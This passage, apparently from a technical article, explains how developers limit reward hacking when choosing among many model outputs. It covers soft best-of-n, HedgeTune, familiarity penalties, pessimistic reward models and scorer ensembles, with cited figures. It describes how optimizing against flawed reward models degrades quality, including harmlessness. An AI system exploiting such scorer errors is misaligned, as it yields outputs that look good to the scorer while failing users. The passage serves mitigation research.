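Softer selection reduces the noise share when the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them. It has no effect on the share if average quality rises linearly with score, because the share is then the same at any strictness.

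In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding how strict selection should be. It uses a set of answers with both reward model scores and true ratings. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the β at which score rank and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected answers. If the correlation is still positive, stricter selection would raise quality, and if it is negative, selection is already too strict. For ordinary best-of-n, it solves for n in a similar way. HedgeTune can also use the ratings from a two-scorer measurement, provided they cover answers across the range of scores.

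As n grows and selection gets stricter, quality can rise, fall and rise again if the average quality at each score follows that pattern along the score range. The paper's claim that quality has at most one peak or trough, whatever the scorer, is therefore too general. A developer should test several values of n and not stop at the first peak.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one post and made the scores match true quality except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. When n was about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with the best β selected summaries with around 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n did at the same n.

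Drawing fewer answers might have achieved much of this with less compute, because ordinary best-of-n already comes close to the highest mean score possible for a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Soft selection makes most sense for a developer who has already generated a large set of answers.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive upper limits on how far ordinary and soft best-of-n can fall short of the best possible answer. The limit for ordinary best-of-n depends on the scorer's largest error on any answer. The limit for soft best-of-n depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a term for not always choosing the top answer. Ordinary best-of-n has the better guarantee when the scorer is perfect, while soft best-of-n can have the better one when some errors are very large.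 These guarantees don't prove which method gives better results in practice.

Their experiment used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and up to 256 answers per prompt. With a strong reward model, selection greatly improved a judge's harmlessness ratings. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-n eventually made the answers worse. Softer selection reduced the damage, but ratings stayed close to the starting level at every setting because softening couldn't supply information that the weak reward model lacked.

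### Penalties for uncertain scores

Another approach is to shrink less reliable scores further toward the mean. In the earlier example with an erratic group, keeping the top 2% by raw score gave a realized gain of 0.82. If the developer knew the size of the errors, they could multiply each score's distance from the mean by its reliability, which is 0.1 in the erratic group and 0.8 in the other. Keeping the top 2% of the shrunken scores would give a gain of 2.13.

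Developers rarely know how large the reward model's error is on each answer. The ensemble penalty estimates this error from disagreement between reward models, but an error they all share causes no disagreement.

*From Curiosity to Caution* instead penalizes unfamiliar answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the score. The network trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows accuracy at n = 512 with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

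| Test | Reward model | Penalty alone | Reward model minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so the model's scores were evidently misleading when selection was that strict. Part of the benefit probably came from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, apparently because it lacked the required final line. A simple format check would also have rejected it.

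Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. They repeatedly use an ordinary reward model to pick the best of several answers. They then adjust it to score those winners lower relative to a reference model's answers, while still fitting the original human comparisons. This lowers high scores that the comparisons don't support, without new human labels. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the selected summary to one written by a person.

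| n | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

Without selection, the win rate was 25.6%. The pessimistic reward model was ahead at every n, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6. Its results rose and fell by 2 or 3 points as n grew, so sampling error may be about that large. These figures come from choosing among summaries at the time of use, so they don't show how much of the advantage a model would keep after training on the selected ones.

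The same paper tested both reward models in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the win rate was 40.8% with the pessimistic model and 7.2% with the ordinary one. Adding the penalty, a standard precaution, raised the ordinary model's result to 40.2%, almost the same improvement as switching to the pessimistic model.

### How to spend a fixed budget

A developer can pay for more answers, more scorers or more human comparisons, and can compare these options using the formula R = iρσ_q. If ρ = 0.5, σ_q = 1 and n = 16, which gives i = 1.77, the realized gain is 1.77 × 0.5 = 0.88.

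- Raising n from 16 to 64 increases the gain to 2.34 × 0.5 = 1.17. The noise share stays at 75%.
- Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the gain to 1.77 × 0.7 = 1.24. The noise share falls to 51%.

The more accurate scorer does better on both counts. It also avoids stricter selection, which may not work well with real reward models. The advantage of more accurate scoring grows with n, because each increase in n adds less selection intensity.

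Reaching ρ = 0.7 takes three scorers if their errors are independent. Scoring 16 answers with three scorers takes 48 scores, while scoring 64 answers once each takes 64 scores and four times as many answers. If every scorer uses the same compute per score, the three-scorer option therefore takes less compute in total, no matter how much is needed to write an answer.

Shared errors can reverse the result. Every row of the next table uses 64 scores per prompt and starts from scorers with ρ = 0.5.

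| Scorers | Answers per prompt | Realized gain, independent errors | Realized gain, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.21 | 0.87 |

When the scorers' errors are independent, four scorers with 16 answers do best. When the scorers share half their error variance, one scorer with 64 answers does best, although the rows with fewer answers also save the compute needed to generate them. Even an unlimited number of these correlated scorers would not raise the gain from 16 answers above 1.12.

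*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers, which takes less computation than training three separate reward models. The two approaches reached similar gold scores in reinforcement learning. But the three outputs share nearly all their parameters, so combining them is unlikely to correct errors that come from the underlying model.

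More human comparisons can also improve a single scorer, but the experiments of Aouad and colleagues suggest that the benefit grows slowly.

Dividing the comparisons among several reward models would make their errors more independent, but each would learn from less data. Coste and colleagues gave every reward model the full set because smaller sets made the models less accurate. They also found that ensembles still helped when they increased the training data or the size of the reward models, so a developer can combine ensembles with either change.
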